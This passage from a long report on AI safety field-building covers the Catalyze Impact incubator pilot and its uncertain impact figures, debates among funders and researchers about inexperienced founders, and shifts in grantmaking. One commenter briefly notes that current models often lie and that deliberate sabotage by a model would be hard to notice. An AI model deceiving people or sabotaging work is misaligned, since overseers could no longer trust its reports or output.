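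The average of 11 months has a similar weakness. If nine people each estimated 6 months and a tenth estimated 56, the average would be 11, though nearly everyone had reported about half that. It is also unclear how Catalyze counted people who would never have founded anything without the program, since they have no later founding date to compare with. The average in the report to donors seems to cover all participants, but in the job advertisement Catalyze wrote that the program "either enabled the founding" of an organization or sped it up by 11 months.

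Answering either question also requires people to estimate what would have happened otherwise, which they can easily get wrong. The founders had just received advice, made friends and been introduced to donors, so they had reasons to answer generously, especially if they hoped for more help. They also answered before they knew whether their organizations would survive.

In a testimonial for Catalyze, Mehta said, "I cannot imagine a scenario where Coordinal would exist without Catalyze." A year later, with Coordinal winding down, Mehta still wrote warmly about the program but wondered whether having no organization would have been better. Mehta may well have been right both times, because a program can cause an organization to exist, or to exist 11 months sooner, without making the founder's work more useful than it would have been on an independent grant.

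The founders' previous careers suggest that some would have done safety work anyway. Three of the five founders behind Catalyze's examples were MATS alumni, and most MATS alumni stay in the field, so Catalyze's program may mainly have changed where these founders worked. The participants' ratings include a guess at how much that change was worth, but they count only its effect on the participants, not on the organizations that might have hired them or the projects that donors would otherwise have funded.

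With more than 200 applicants, Catalyze could better judge its program's effect by comparing participants with the applicants it narrowly rejected, tracking how many of them founded organizations, raised money or did safety research elsewhere. The participants would probably still be somewhat stronger, so selection would explain part of any difference. With about 20 people in each group, chance alone could also produce a fairly large gap. If four in ten organizations founded by participants survived and two in ten founded by rejected applicants did, the program might have doubled the survival rate or had no effect, and Catalyze would need several cohorts to find out which.

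### Catalyze's plans after the pilot

In September 2025, Catalyze announced that it would run several programs a year from 2026, each aimed at a particular gap in the field. It advertised two jobs, one leading the programs and the other finding founders, at salaries of about $75,000 to $150,000. These would be its second and third hires, and either might grow into a co-founder of Catalyze. It preferred people in the San Francisco Bay Area and planned to open a US office by the end of the year. The program lead would also measure participants' satisfaction, the money they raised and the impact of their organizations, which could provide some of the information missing from the pilot's record.

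By then, Catalyze had also changed its view of what the field lacked. In 2023 it had started from a shortage of research jobs, but now it wrote that funding existed and that the main shortage was of talented founders. This might have surprised the pilot's founders, because ten of the eleven organizations had together asked for roughly $5 million or more, and even the three that Catalyze held up as examples initially raised less than a quarter of what they wanted. But Coefficient Giving turned Coordinal down because it wanted a founder with more research experience, not because it lacked money. An incubator can supply advice and introductions much faster than research experience.

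## What funders, founders and critics say can go wrong

Neel Nanda, a MATS mentor who works on interpretability (the study of how AI models work inside), generally advises people to get some experience in AI safety before they found anything. In the comments on Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders*, Nanda wrote that junior employees can defer to a mentor, but founders must constantly judge what is best and often never find out that they were wrong. He struggled to think of an organization that had gone well without at least one highly experienced co-founder. To him, most attempts to start interpretability organizations seemed doomed, even though they could follow existing research agendas.

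Kidd replied that people learn founding, like research, best by doing it. He reminded Nanda that Nanda had relatively few papers and little mentoring experience when Kidd first invited him to mentor at MATS, and had since become one of the field's most influential mentors. Mentoring is only partly comparable to founding an organization, since a new mentor joins a program that other people run. Another reader asked whether Apollo Research had started with anyone highly experienced. Someone named its chief operating officer, but someone else objected that this person's experience was not in AI safety.

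Later in the thread, Kidd agreed that strong researchers should found research organizations, but he still thought people could learn on the job in field-building, advocacy or product development. A critic replied that advocates also need to understand what they are advocating.

Nanda had no objection to newcomers who team up with an experienced co-founder, as Catalyze intended its participants to do. But seven of the pilot's eleven organizations named only one founder, so many went ahead without such a partner.

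Founding also takes time away from research. A Redwood Research executive wrote in the same thread that leading a research organization involves a lot of thinking about research, and admitted to being more drawn to original intellectual work than was best for Redwood. Kidd thought that staying close to the research becomes much harder for leaders as an organization grows.

Like independent researchers, founders depend on the next grant, but they may also have employees to pay. More money in the field has not made grants predictable. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the larger funders, recommended about $63 million in its main 2026 round, more than twice its highest estimate. But the head of the company that runs the process said it had delayed decisions, and that some applications its evaluators wanted to fund did not go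 forward.

### Applicants who learn what selectors want

Kidd argued that a fast-growing field could protect its quality by setting high standards for grants and training programs. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure and has long experience choosing grants for the LTFF, answered that some rejected people feel they deserve the field's money and start working against the selection process, which makes every sign of talent less reliable. In the worst case, he said, groups form that try to worsen the field's judgment so they can get in.

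The two argued about whether this was already happening at MATS. Kidd said MATS had raised its standards with every program. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and mentors' ratings, coding scores and job placements had all improved. Habryka thought the typical participant had become worse, and that half of them couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. He added that the acceptance rate would also fall if more people were gaming the application.

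Kidd rejected the claim about half the participants. Someone who attended both the fourth and eighth programs guessed that quality had gone down slightly, although the fourth had more very weak participants. Most people in the eighth program were very concerned about existential risk, but some seemed never to have thought about it.

Kidd and Habryka were partly measuring different things. Kidd agreed that more and more mentors mainly wanted people who were good at carrying out research, usually machine learning experiments, and he thought this was good. Habryka wanted founders who had thought hard about which problems matter. A program can get better at finding the people these mentors want while fewer of its participants have thought hard about that question.

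The problem may be worse for incubators, because motives are harder to test than code. Catalyze planned to select "value-aligned" people to avoid both founders with too little ambition for AI safety and organizations that advance capabilities. Applicants can learn to sound value-aligned, but they would find it harder to keep this up through two months of joint projects, so the online phase may have been a better test than the application.

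### Who steers a new organization?

Another commenter on Kidd's post distinguished people who want to lead a large number of researchers from "reluctant founders", who see research that needs doing but can't do it all themselves, so they build a team. Customers eventually correct an ordinary startup, but an AI safety non-profit is corrected mostly by its funders, the big AI companies and whatever has prestige in the San Francisco Bay Area. The commenter expected the first group to end up doing work that AI companies and the largest funder already liked, and had more hope for founders closer to research.

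Kidd liked this comment and said MATS tries to avoid the problem by choosing some mentors for the diversity of their views and making people declare conflicts of interest. These measures may work inside a training program, but they don't change who funds organizations afterwards. The thirteen funders in Manifund's main table expect to give roughly $1.85 billion in 2026, with some money counted twice. More than half of that comes from Coefficient Giving. The second-largest funder is the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI.

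Coefficient Giving has tried to keep its financial interests from influencing its judgment. When it invests in for-profit AI companies, it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so it doesn't profit if policy favors those companies. But founders still need to persuade the same funder, and will probably shape their plans to suit it.

Investors can also steer founders. One commenter feared that founders who seek venture capital would come up with "nice-sounding but ultimately useless ideas". Kidd answered that he had seen for-profit safety startups he liked and others he didn't. Hobbhahn had recommended in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that founders check whether an investor's vision fits their strategy and be honest about their goals, because otherwise founder and investor will end up in conflict.

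A related worry is that founders will copy what already exists. One commenter saw little point in a fifth company for AI evaluations, which test what models can do and how they behave, or a fourth interpretability lab. The commenter argued that the best reason to found something is that everyone else has overlooked a problem, and that founders won't find such a problem by joining incubators, circulating pitches and asking for feedback, because the people they ask have overlooked it too.

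Kidd thought that feedback on pitches could reveal gaps and that many funders have long lists of things they want built. He also counted only three or four decent-sized evaluation organizations, too few to test large, constantly changing models for every kind of danger. Duplication seems a fairly small problem if copies can specialize or merge. In Catalyze's pilot, Mehta and Thibodeau each planned to automate safety research, then teamed up. Overlooked problems are harder to deal with because nobody lists them. This is one reason EA Funds gives for letting anyone apply to its new fund. It expects many of its best grants to be for things it wouldn't have known to ask for.

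### Safety organizations that speed up AI

In his most specific prediction, Habryka wrote that if the field encourages young people to start safety organizations, the default result will be companies that make vaguely safety-related reinforcement learning environments and sell them to big AI companies. These environments are practice tasks on which AI models train by trial and error. He guessed that such companies would make things worse.

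Kidd knew of two such companies that had come out of the AI safety community, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organizations that promote safety. Habryka replied that the business had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more would appear within one or two years. There is at least one more such company, Trajectory Labs, which builds safety evaluations and reinforcement learning environments for leading AI companies. GovAI's *Entrepreneur-in-Residence* (2026), the research organization's advertisement for a founder position, mentions Trajectory Labs as an organization started by GovAI alumni.

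Such companies don't necessarily do harm. Another commenter argued that today's models lie and write insecure code so often that deliberate sabotage would be hard to notice, and that it would stand out if training made them more honest and careful. Habryka accepted that some environments might help, but expected AI companies to use most of them as general training material that makes models more capable.

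People in the field can also lead others into capabilities work without selling anything. One commenter spent much of 2018 to 2020 helping with recruitment workshops for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organization. The commenter's clearest effect on any participant was to interest someone in AI safety who had seemed uninterested, and who then quit a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities at OpenAI. The commenter still thought the workshops had probably done more good than harm. Kidd estimated that only about 2% of MATS alumni worked on capabilities at leading AI companies, though another 22% did safety work at for-profit companies, and he accepted that some people doubt the value of that work.

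One commenter thought founders should be cautious because a new safety organization can do unlimited damage, whereas investors in an ordinary startup can lose only what they put in. Kidd considered serious damage fairly unlikely, since the whole economy is already pushing AI forward and a small organization adds little to that. Hobbhahn had similarly written in 2023 that a group with less than about $50 million probably couldn't train models close to the most advanced ones.

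Kidd made an exception for founders who start a new frontier AI company. The first commenter on his post suggested that the central examples of AI safety founders were the people behind Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind, but Kidd's list of successful safety founders left them out. If they belong on it, a few companies may affect the overall result more than all 150 smaller organizations.

### The failures Catalyze expected

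Catalyze Impact had considered many of these risks in 2023. Its proposal on Manifund rated how likely each failure was:

| Possible failure | Likelihood | What Catalyze planned to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Many of the new organizations have little impact | Medium to high | Choose people who are easy to work with, recruit a large group and build a network of funders |
| Catalyze can't raise enough for an ambitious program | Medium | Apply to several funders and approach wealthy individuals |
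| The money would have done more good elsewhere | Medium | Where possible, raise money from outside the field |
| Participants would have spent their time better elsewhere | Medium | Nothing listed |
| Fewer than seven suitable researchers with promising plans join | Medium | Start looking early |
| Fewer than seven suitable entrepreneurs join | Low | Start looking early |
| Catalyze chooses the wrong research plans | Low | Ask outside experts |
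| New organizations advance capabilities more than safety | Low | Check motives, and help founders write protective charters and vet investors |

Catalyze was more worried about finding researchers than about finding entrepreneurs, which fits Nanda's view that experience in the field is harder to find. Its most detailed precautions were for the capabilities risk, which it considered unlikely but which could do the most damage.

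Kidd had similar doubts when he gave Catalyze $15,000. He wrote that Bos and Kozaronek had little experience founding or growing organizations, and that nobody on the core team seemed to have much experience choosing AI safety grants. He also worried that the program might help projects that mostly advanced capabilities, and that there might not yet be enough senior research talent for many viable organizations. He recommended a small trial first and more experienced advisers. He funded Catalyze anyway, partly because he saw nobody else preparing to run such an incubator.

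Kidd also had several interests in Catalyze's success, all of which he disclosed. He advised Catalyze and co-led MATS. He expected many possible participants to be MATS alumni, and funders might judge MATS by what its alumni achieved. He was also a co-founder and board member of the London office where Catalyze hoped to hold the program.

Most people in these debates run, fund or train people for AI safety organizations. Their claims are most useful when they go against the speaker's interests, as when Catalyze told possible donors that many of its organizations might achieve little, or when Kidd conceded that research organizations need strong researchers. Their claims are much weaker evidence of how often new organizations succeed. Nanda and Kidd both argued from organizations they knew, and successful ones are easier to remember. Founders who failed and left the field, and researchers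 who are happy working alone, also have less reason to join a discussion about founding.

### Funders became much keener on founders

In 2023, Ajeya Cotra was the only person at Open Philanthropy who focused mainly on funding technical AI safety research. She wrote in a comment on Hobbhahn's post that Open Philanthropy had a "different and higher bar" for paying someone to start an organization than for paying the same person to train or change careers. She said grants to new organizations, especially those with young and inexperienced founders, often brought complications that other grants didn't. She was very uncertain about the right policy and had too little time to work one out.

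In September 2026, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building for 2024 and $351 million for 2025. Coefficient Giving expected to commit more than $1 billion for 2026, and had committed $352 million in August alone. Most grants now need active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient Giving also now considers it part of its job to help create organizations it thinks should exist.

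That month, Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind*, a public call for "philanthropic founders" who care more about solving big problems than making big profits. It offers a bounty to people who refer successful founders. According to Manifund, the sums start at $200,000 and can exceed $200 million.

Its best-known recent funding went to people with exceptional records. It gave $160 million to a new organization led by the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving. It also approved $10 million for an institute planned by Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, 12 days after first speaking with him. It particularly hopes that staff at leading AI companies will start their own projects. But it turned Mehta down in April 2026 for lack of research experience. Founders it already trusts can get far more money than in 2023, but newcomers may still have to meet a high standard.

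Other programs offer smaller amounts to less established founders. GovAI pays founders a salary for 12 months and arranges about $150,000 in seed funding from partners. BlueDot Impact's *Incubator Week* lasts five days and can lead to a grant of up to $200,000 within two weeks. The first one had seven participants and aimed to produce at least one pair of co-founders. Shortly afterwards, *A BlueDot incubator v1* reported that the team was still working out whether it had. Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, will host three to six founding teams for six months from January 2027.

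The newest program, a two-week co-founding sprint run by the group AI Safety Founders, started in December 2026. *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch*, by keesbrinkmans (2026), one of the organizers, describes how the group received funding before it had designed the program or recruited participants. The first two days brought only five sign-ups, three of them spam. Selective emails to possible participants worked better, and the sprint filled its 30 places and turned some people away. The organizer called the participants top quality, but it is too early to know what they will found.

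### What happened to grants for individuals

Small grants became more common and long ones harder to find. According to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, the LTFF made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million between March 2022 and March 2023. Manifund counts only 20 public LTFF grants for 2025, and the fund closed in August 2026.

In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the LTFF's outgoing lead wrote that the managers had other valuable work to do and that other funders had since arrived. Grants to individuals had also caused legal difficulties for the charity that housed the fund. The new fund still accepts applications from individuals, but it started with only about $1 million.

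In September 2026, Coefficient Giving handed its career-change grantmaking over to BlueDot Impact. By November, BlueDot had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, nearly all in 2026. That is about as much as the LTFF gave in its busy year, but the average grant was only about $7,200, less than one month's pay at the LTFF's typical stipend of $100,000 a year. Some of BlueDot's grants are much larger, and some go to biosecurity, events or travel.

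Independent researchers can still apply to Manifund and to newer funders such as Lightcone Commons, Habryka's funding platform, which expected to give individuals and organizations about $45 million in its first round. But the largest funder has reversed its emphasis since 2023, when it found founders harder to fund than people changing careers. It now looks for founders itself, and another organization handles the career grants.

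### Between working alone and founding

Someone who wants colleagues doesn't have to start a permanent organization right away. The main alternatives solve different problems:

| Arrangement | What it adds to solo work | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Trial group of two to five people | Colleagues, and an easy way to stop | Experienced supervision and longer-term money |
| Fiscal sponsorship | Help with payroll, accounts and legal duties | Colleagues, supervision and the next grant |
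| Team inside an existing organization | Colleagues, experienced managers and an established office | Freedom to choose the work |

Hobbhahn thought funders that hesitate to back a new organization might be willing to pay for a trial group that could become one. A group can combine the trial with fiscal sponsorship to avoid spending half a year on paperwork for something it may abandon. It would lose little if the partnership failed, but this approach wouldn't address Nanda's objection unless at least one member had experience.

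A team inside an existing organization does help with that. One commenter on Hobbhahn's post preferred such teams for another reason, arguing that more independent organizations mean more chances to leak dangerous information, advance capabilities by accident or fight with one another. The commenter wanted new teams to be fully subordinate to established organizations. That might prevent some accidents, but it would also stop a team from pursuing an idea its host had overlooked or disliked.

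A project can also start inside an organization and become independent later. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had supported university AI safety groups for some time before it looked for a second co-founder to turn this work into a separate organization. It offered to pay for the early work, but the co-founder's longer commitment depended on the project raising money. GovAI lets its founders launch an organization, start a project inside an existing one, or decide not to launch anything.

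The availability of such places depends on whether existing organizations can grow, which Hobbhahn doubted in 2023. Coefficient Giving is now funding some of them to grow. It recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI and plans to roughly triple its capacity.
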